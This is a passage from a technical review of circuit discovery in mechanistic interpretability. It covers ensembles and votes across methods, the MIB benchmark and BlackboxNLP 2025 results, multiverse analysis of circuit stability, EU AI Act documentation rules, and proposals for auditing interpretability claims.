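A researcher can also average the scores that several runs or methods give each edge, and keep the edges with the highest averages. Averaging reduces random error in the scores, but it can mix parts of different mechanisms. Suppose a model has one route to the answer through edges $a$ and $b$ and another through $c$ and $d$, and each route needs both of its edges:

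| Edge | Score from method 1 | Score from method 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| $b$ | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $c$ | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| $d$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the circuit is limited to two edges, method 1 picks $a$ and $b$, and method 2 picks $c$ and $d$. Both circuits work. Edges $c$ and $a$ have the highest averages, but they come from different routes and do nothing together.

Finally, one method's output can serve as the starting point for another, which is called a warm start. This lets a slow, precise method correct the errors of a fast one. However, starting from the first circuit makes the second search less likely to find an alternative, so similar results from the two methods are weak evidence for either circuit.

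Whichever rule the researcher uses, the combined circuit is new, and the researcher has not tested it in any of the searches. It needs a faithfulness test on fresh prompts, alongside single circuits of the same size.

### How well shared edges work on their own

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on intersections and votes. They had ACDC circuits for each of five Pythia models under five input conditions (four token-frequency bands and a mixed control), with three samples per condition.

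| Model | Overlap between ACDC circuits from two samples of one condition | Overlap between EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of the same size | Accuracy kept by edges common to all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 60% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 42% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 32% | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 36% | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 28% | 13.7% |

The last column gives accuracy as a share of the full circuits' accuracy. This share falls steadily as the models get larger. But when the researchers kept every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits in every model above 70M parameters. They left out the smallest model because its low accuracy made the estimate unstable.

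A simple calculation shows how the two rules can differ so much. If each of the five conditions' circuits has an 80% chance of including a useful edge, the edge appears in all five only 33% of the time, but in at least three 94% of the time.

An intersection sometimes does better than this. The 11 edges shared by all 20 of Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits gave over 90% accuracy. However, their test only required the right name to score higher than one other name, while the Pythia circuits had to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary.

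Majority voting across the three samples raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments. The vote removes most of the edges specific to one condition, since 87–93% of them appeared in only one sample. Of the edges common to all conditions, 57–82% appeared in all three samples.

These results show that one shared set of edges is enough for every condition, but they don't show that the remaining edges are noise. Suppose a model had two interchangeable mechanisms, and ACDC happened to pick one in three conditions and the other in two. The vote would keep the first, which works in every condition, and delete the second.

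Bayat Makou and colleagues had another reason to believe that the model uses one mechanism. They copied the residual stream at the final token of one prompt into a run on a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied signal at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a late layer's residual stream may already contain the answer, regardless of which edges computed it.

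Their positive control is more reassuring, because it shows that the method can find separate mechanisms when they exist. They trained small transformers on a task where the model must copy a token from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. The same search and tests detected the difference in both the circuits' structure and their function.

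### Votes over thresholds and subsets of data

A vote only measures robustness to whatever varied between the runs. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the pruning thresholds. It starts with one attribution graph for a prompt, whose nodes are features that a separately trained network extracts from the model's signals. It prunes this graph under several settings and labels each surviving edge as core if it appears in every version, contingent if it appears in at least half but not all, and noise if it appears in fewer than half.

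The settings have to prune the graph in different ways. If a researcher keeps the top 100, 200 and 500 edges from one ranking, the intersection is always the top 100, so their agreement is trivial. Parekh avoids this by pairing strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa. For Gemma-2-2B, the core was identical to the result of a single setting on all 50 prompts with three nested settings, but on only eight with nine crossed settings.

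The core was about 40 times smaller than the union. With the crossed settings, it retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. But on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, it retained no more weight than random edges from the union, so the edges that survived every threshold were not always important.

Parekh suggests reporting contingent edges as alternative pathways, and in one analysis they carried 45% of the total influence. The core retained 78% in the same setting, so the two figures must measure different things. But a vote over thresholds can't identify alternative pathways, because every version comes from the same graph with the same edge weights. A contingent edge may just be a weak one.

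*Certified Circuits*, by contrast, votes over random subsets of the prompts. If a decision to include or exclude an edge needs more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, the number of changes to the dataset that the method can guarantee against is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of leaving out each prompt. With $\tau = 0.9$ and 90% of prompts left out, $r$ is 4. Leaving out 99% raises it to 50, but then each search sees only 1% of the data.

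On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were at least as accurate. Many of the edges EAP-IG selects therefore seem unnecessary for accuracy. But if two edges can replace each other and each appears in half of the circuits, the method abstains on both, and the certified circuit lacks a step that every individual circuit had. In such cases, it is worth testing whether adding back either edge improves the circuit.

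### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers need a common test to find out whether combining methods gives better circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) for this kind of comparison. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted version, and researchers submit their circuits for scoring on private test prompts.

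A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark measures each circuit's normalised faithfulness $f$, on which the full model scores 1, and summarises the results in two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task more strongly, and it can exceed 1. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that match the model more closely, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

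Large circuits dominate both scores. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the range of sizes, while circuits with up to 2% of the edges, which people can hope to understand, account for a fiftieth. If a method's circuits failed completely at every tested size up to 2% but matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.034, close to the leading scores of 0.02–0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Small differences in CMD are therefore weak evidence about the quality of small circuits.

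### Ensembles in the 2025 shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried three ensembles:

- The **parallel** ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG.
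- The **sequential** ensemble gives Edge Pruning a warm start. Edges with high EAP-IG scores begin with a high probability of being on, and 1,000 training steps then adjust the switches.
- The **hybrid** ensemble averages the scores from all four methods, including the warm-started Edge Pruning.

They also tried taking each edge's highest score, which resembles a union, and its lowest, which resembles an intersection. Averaging worked best. On the private test set, the results were:

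| Method | CPR, IOI in GPT-2 small | CPR, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | CPR, multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrid ensemble raised average CPR by 15% but left CMD unchanged. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, have 2.43 times the full model's effect on the logit difference. The hybrid was therefore better at finding edges that help with the task, but its circuits didn't match the full model more closely.

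The parallel ensemble improved both IOI results, but it did worse on multiple choice, so its average didn't change. The sequential ensemble did better on average, but Mondorf and colleagues compare it only with EAP-IG, not with Edge Pruning from an ordinary start. So the improvement may come from Edge Pruning itself rather than from combining the two methods.

### Resampled scores and integer programming

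In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG to score edges but changed how they selected them. They recomputed the scores on ten resampled datasets. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges scored positive in some samples and negative in others, so it was unclear whether those edges helped or hurt.

Their filter removes an edge unless the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

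lies clearly on one side of zero, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores. This is more lenient than the 95% interval it resembles. The spread between bootstrap samples already estimates the sampling error, so dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. An edge with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08 passes, although a proper interval would run from −0.06 to 0.26.

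They also replaced the usual greedy selection with an integer program, which finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices under a set of constraints. If $a_e$ is the score of edge $e$, and $x_e$ is 1 when the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise, the program solves

$$\max \sum_e a_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k$$

Further constraints require every component in the circuit, except the input and output, to have both an incoming and an outgoing edge. Some versions also require a minimum share of the edges to have positive scores.

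The integer program found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are inaccurate. Another likely problem is that adding up the scores assumes that the edges' effects are independent, so even a perfect solver would optimise the wrong quantity when edges interact.

On the public test sets, their chosen combinations improved CPR by up to 11% and CMD by up to 5%, each in four of six model-task pairs. Each metric was worse in the other two pairs. On the private multiple-choice test with Llama-3.1, which wasn't among those six pairs, Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.45 for this team's entry and 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

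Used alone on the validation sets, the bootstrap filter improved CPR in all six pairs but worsened CMD in four. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Requiring a minimum share of positive edges brought it down to 0.157, so part of the problem was a poor balance between helpful and harmful edges. The filter may also remove edges that the model uses. For example, an edge that helps on ABBA prompts and hurts on BABA prompts has an average score near zero, so its sign depends on the mix of prompts in the sample.

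Arad and colleagues conclude that ensembles and filtering are promising, but that the best method depended on the metric. They didn't compare how much compute the methods used, which matters because an ensemble runs several methods.

### What agreement between methods proves

Agreement between several methods is better evidence for an edge the more independent their errors are. Suppose three methods each miss an important edge 20% of the time. All three miss it in only 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% of cases if they miss it for the same reason, and then the second and third methods add nothing.

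EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG all use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a single edge's signal, and researchers usually run them with the same corrupted prompts and metric. Their agreement therefore suggests that the estimate is stable, but not that single-edge effects identify the right circuit. Even exact measurements of those effects would match EAP in scoring both inputs to an OR gate as unimportant.

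A method can also look better than it is when its search uses the same ablation as the benchmark's test. The benchmark always tests circuits with signals from corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when its search used the same signals and 0.29 when it used averages. They expected the lower CMD because the search then resembles the test.

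The ranking reversed on a model that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. They measured how often each method scored a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit, so guessing would give 50%. EAP with averages got 78%, and EAP with corrupted prompts got 73%. Exact patching of single edges got 28%, although it had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2 small. This is only one artificial model, but it shows that a method can do well on faithfulness without ranking the right edges highest.

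Low agreement between methods is also hard to interpret. In all five of Bayat Makou and colleagues' models, EAP-IG and ACDC circuits overlapped about three quarters as much as two ACDC circuits from different samples did. Much of the apparent disagreement between the methods may therefore come from ACDC's own variation across samples.

Methods can also support the same conclusion while selecting different edges. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach at least half of the model's accuracy. At those sizes, its circuits did at most 4.6 percentage points better on the frequency band they came from than on other bands. ACDC gave a similar result, so both methods suggest that the model doesn't need a separate circuit for each band. However, both relied on the same task and accuracy measure.

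Circuits can overlap far more than chance predicts and still share few edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits from 7,561 specifications (full sets of analytic choices), which yielded 3,218 distinct circuits. The average overlap was 14%, about 45 times what random circuits of the median size would have. But the median pair overlapped by 4%, so two typical 200-edge circuits would share about 15 edges.

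Agreement is more persuasive if the methods differ in their ablation, metric and way of choosing edges. Even then, it doesn't show that only the agreed edges could produce the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning can each return several good circuits with little overlap, so two methods may return the same circuit just because both favour edges with large individual effects. A researcher can check this by excluding the agreed edges and running each method again. If the methods still find circuits that pass, then alternatives exist and the agreement came from a bias the methods share.

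## Reporting a family of circuits

Researchers who find several circuits for a behaviour can report the circuit family, which is the set of all the circuits that passed the stated tests. This is more informative than publishing only the best circuit, which would not show readers how much the result depended on the settings that produced it.

### What to put in the report

Suppose a researcher searches for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with three discovery methods, two ablations, two sets of templates and 20 samples of prompts for each combination. That makes 240 specifications. With invented figures, the summary might look like this:

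| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Specifications tried | 240 |
| Pass mark, fixed in advance | Normalised faithfulness between 0.85 and 1.15 on fresh prompts |
| Circuits that passed | 150 (110 of 120 with corrupted prompts, 40 of 120 with zeros) |
| Size | 300 to 600 edges, median 400 |
| Faithfulness of those that passed | 0.85 to 1.09, median 0.93 |
| How often edges appear | 12 edges in all 150 circuits, 140 in more than half, 3,000 in at least one |
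| Median overlap of two circuits | 20%, compared with 0.6% for random circuits of the same size |
| "A name mover head writes to the output" | True of all 150 |
| "Duplicate token heads feed the S-inhibition heads" | True of 90 |

The failures matter because they change the mix of circuits left in the family. Searches with corrupted prompts make up half of the specifications here but 73% of the circuits that passed, so any average over the family mostly describes them. Edge frequencies also depend on this mix. If an edge appears in 80% of the circuits, that figure would change if the researcher added another method that favours different edges, so it isn't the probability that the edge is part of what the model does. Reporting the frequencies separately for each method helps.

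The last two rows are probably the most useful to a reader. A conclusion can hold across the whole family even if the circuits have few edges in common. In the ten-edge example, no edge belongs to all 252 minimal circuits, but each circuit contains exactly five of the same ten edges. Before seeing the results, the researcher should write each conclusion as a rule that a program can check on every circuit.

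Such a rule can check which heads a circuit contains, but not what they do. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that assigning a head a role such as "name mover" requires an intervention test of that specific role, even if the behaviour depends on the head, its signals contain the relevant information and researchers can reverse the effect of ablating it.

Méloux and colleagues similarly advise researchers to report both the average overlap between bootstrapped circuits and how much the circuits' error rates vary. They also want researchers to justify their settings, disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings, and vary the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's input, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average,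 at an amplitude of about 0.2, so a circuit found at one noise level may not describe what happens at another.

They suggest that researchers could eventually report a probability distribution over circuits, using the bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation. That distribution would describe the circuits that the search returns, which aren't necessarily the ones the model contains.

A list of results also doesn't explain why the researcher thinks they support a causal claim. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions, the ones that allow the evidence to single out one explanation. For a circuit, one such assumption might be that no other set of edges could produce the behaviour.

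### Seven analytic choices on one task

Ajay Mahale reported a family on a much larger scale in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The study is a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat an analysis under every defensible combination of choices. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual error bars cover only the uncertainty that remains after researchers pick one combination.

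Mahale crossed seven choices on GPT-2 small and IOI, taking every option from published code:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 |
| Ablation | 7 |
| Corrupted prompts | 4, for the five ablations that use them |
| Metric | 4 |
| Threshold | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Sample of prompts | 5 |

This gives 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 52% of those, no circuit met the threshold, and the remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit. Mahale published the analysis plan, including the rule for discarding specifications, before the main run.

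A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about the model. In the main version, the statement gave the location of most of the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The aim was to measure how often two analysts with different but reasonable settings would get different statements.

Mahale measured this in two ways. If $N$ specifications produce statements, and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, the modal share is the share that produce the most common one:

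$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random produce different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten specifications produce one statement six times, another three times and a third once. The modal share is 0.6. The flip rate is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0}{10 \times 9} = 1 - \frac{36}{90} = 0.6$$

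The two measures needn't be equal. The modal share would still be 0.6 whatever the other four specifications had produced in place of the modal statement, but the flip rate would be 0.53 if those four had all agreed with each other and 0.67 if they had produced four different statements.

On IOI, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with a modal share of 41.1%, was that the behaviour lies in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was that it lies in a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale says these two statements contradict each other.

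Fixing any one of the seven choices didn't help much:

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

### How much of this comes from circuit size?

Circuit size made a bigger difference than any of the seven choices. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges and removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

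A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and another 27% had 10,000, almost a third of the whole graph. In about 47% of all pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their overlap couldn't exceed 4% even if the larger contained the smaller. The median overlap of 4% is therefore close to what the size differences alone would force, so it isn't good evidence that different edges matter in different circuits.

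Circuit size also explains part of the contradiction between early and late layers. When a circuit touches every head and MLP, the conclusion about layers depends only on how the program divides them up, not on the task. All the circuits with 10,000 edges produced the same statement, which the published counts imply was that the circuit is distributed in the early layers. These circuits account for about two thirds of the specifications that produced that statement, so much of the disagreement is between very large circuits and very small ones.

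But the 27.1% figure is probably too low for the circuits people would want to study, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which always produced the same statement as others of their size. Among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, about 45% of same-size pairs produced different statements. Those statements still included size, but this makes little difference when the number of edges is fixed.

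The random baseline is misleading for the same reason. Overall, random circuits with the same mix of sizes had a flip rate of 67.7%, so they looked more stable than the real ones. Random circuits with 1,000 edges or more nearly always touch every component, so they all produce the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the real ones had a lower flip rate than the random ones (27.5% versus 42.3%). A report on a family should therefore compare real and random circuits separately at each size.

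A more serious concern is that many of these circuits may not do the task. Average accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. If accuracy here means ranking the right name above the other, the smallest circuits performed at about chance. Pairs of circuits also agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.015). One reason may be a lenient pass mark. Just over half of the surviving specifications used comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much removing the circuit damages the model. That damage can be large even if the circuit can't do the task by itself. Only 13 of 3,960 specifications failed on this metric, compared with 63–78% on each of the other three.

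The disagreement also appears in larger circuits, since those with 2,000 edges had a flip rate of 57%. Still, someone should repeat the analysis with a minimum accuracy for every circuit before anyone relies on the exact figures.

This is also a single-author preprint that tests one small model on one task. All its discovery methods belong to the EAP family or use similar gradients. Mahale registered a plan for a second study on Pythia-160M, with 924 searches, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

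### What a flip rate can't show

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a statement is reliable enough for an official filing. The filer lists the defensible specifications, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and calculates the modal share. The statement is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the specifications must agree. No version of the IOI statement met this threshold. Even in the simplest version, which had only two possible answers, 73% of the specifications gave the most common answer.

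The rule spares a regulator from having to decide which settings are right. However, it measures agreement rather than truth, and a company could easily increase agreement by making the statement vaguer or by reporting only circuits with 10,000 edges, which would have given a modal share of 100% in this study.

It could also choose the list of specifications carefully. Adding specifications can never reduce the number of different statements, but it can raise or lower the flip rate. If ten more specifications in the small example all gave the most common statement, the flip rate would fall from 60% to 35%. Mahale calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because the study left out some defensible choices, such as Li and Janson's optimal ablation, but including them could have lowered the rate.

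*Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a cell biology study, shows how large this effect can be. It measured the share of cells that received different predicted fates from equally acceptable analyses. The share was 3.8% with 24 settings of one algorithm and 17.3% with 24 settings spread over two algorithms. Two analysts who each tried eight settings could report figures that differed thirtyfold. Removing any one setting from the original list changed the result by at most half a percentage point, so this check can make a figure look much more robust than it is. A report on circuits should justify its list of specifications and give the flip rate for each discovery method and for all of them together.

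### The link to the EU AI Act

Mahale designed the statements around the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants. Annex IV lists the required contents, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of what people need to interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

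None of these passages requires a circuit. A company could probably describe a system's general logic by explaining its design, inputs and training. The study is therefore relevant if a company chooses to submit a circuit as evidence, but it doesn't show that companies need a stable circuit to comply.

The documentation duties also don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards aren't ready. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), companies that follow the standards will be presumed to comply. How the standards treat explanations could therefore matter more in practice than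 the wording of Annex IV.

Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so its effect before then is unclear.

### Proposals for auditing circuits

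A good report still needs someone to check it, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review isn't enough. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about how small networks learn the mathematics of groups. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

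They propose three additions to peer review:

1. **A shared platform** where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time. Much of this material now sits in forum threads and private messages.
2. **Guidelines that the community writes and revises**, with evidence for each one. Their early examples include testing a method on random models, reporting cases where it fails, and trying several kinds of corrupted prompt.
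3. **A record of what each claim depends on**, down to particular experiments and assumptions. If an assumption turns out to be false, the system lowers its rating of every claim that relies on it and alerts the people who follow those claims.

The third proposal would be particularly useful for circuits. Many claims that a circuit is complete assume that no other circuit exists if the rest of the model fails without it. The eleven-edge example shows that this assumption can be wrong. With a record of dependencies, an auditor could look up every claim that relies on it and would not have to reread the literature.

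Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these dependencies and that a form of probabilistic logic could score the claims, with people checking the results. The scores would depend heavily on the weights someone assigns to each piece of evidence, so they could easily look more precise than they are. The researchers acknowledge that their platform has no users yet, and that they haven't worked out who would enforce the guidelines or how to check very large models. They also warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct.

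### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers disagree about whether it matters that several circuits pass. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the model, so two circuits that do this equally well are equally good. Barez and colleagues lean toward this view, judging methods partly by what people can do with them and asking whether people could do the same safety work just as well without interpretability.

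In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore a well-defined question. They require an explanation to be causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that it describes what is really in the network rather than whatever people find helpful.

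This second view allows a behaviour to have several sufficient circuits. In the ten-edge example, the single true explanation is that ten edges each add 1 to the score and the answer needs a score of 5. All 252 minimal circuits follow from this explanation. It would be wrong to report one of them as "the mechanism", but a description of the whole family could be right.

The other circuits matter on the pragmatic view too. Any one of the 252 circuits correctly predicts the model's answer, but disabling edges 1 to 5 doesn't remove the behaviour, because the other five edges still produce it. Someone who wanted to remove it would have to disable six of the ten edges, which they could only know if they knew about the alternative circuits. A pragmatist who wants control therefore needs much of the same information as someone who wants the true mechanism.

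Lan and colleagues add that practical success also needs a definition. A method may control a model well on a benchmark but fail on cases that arise in real use. Testing on a wider range of inputs and interventions would probably rule out many explanations that work for the wrong reason, which would bring the two views closer together.

They would still disagree about a case like Chen and colleagues' three-edge IOI circuit, which probably picks the right name by a method that the intact model doesn't use. A pragmatist could accept the circuit as an explanation of the model's choices if it predicted them well enough. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, the explanation would be false if the model chooses the name another way, however well the circuit predicted its choices.
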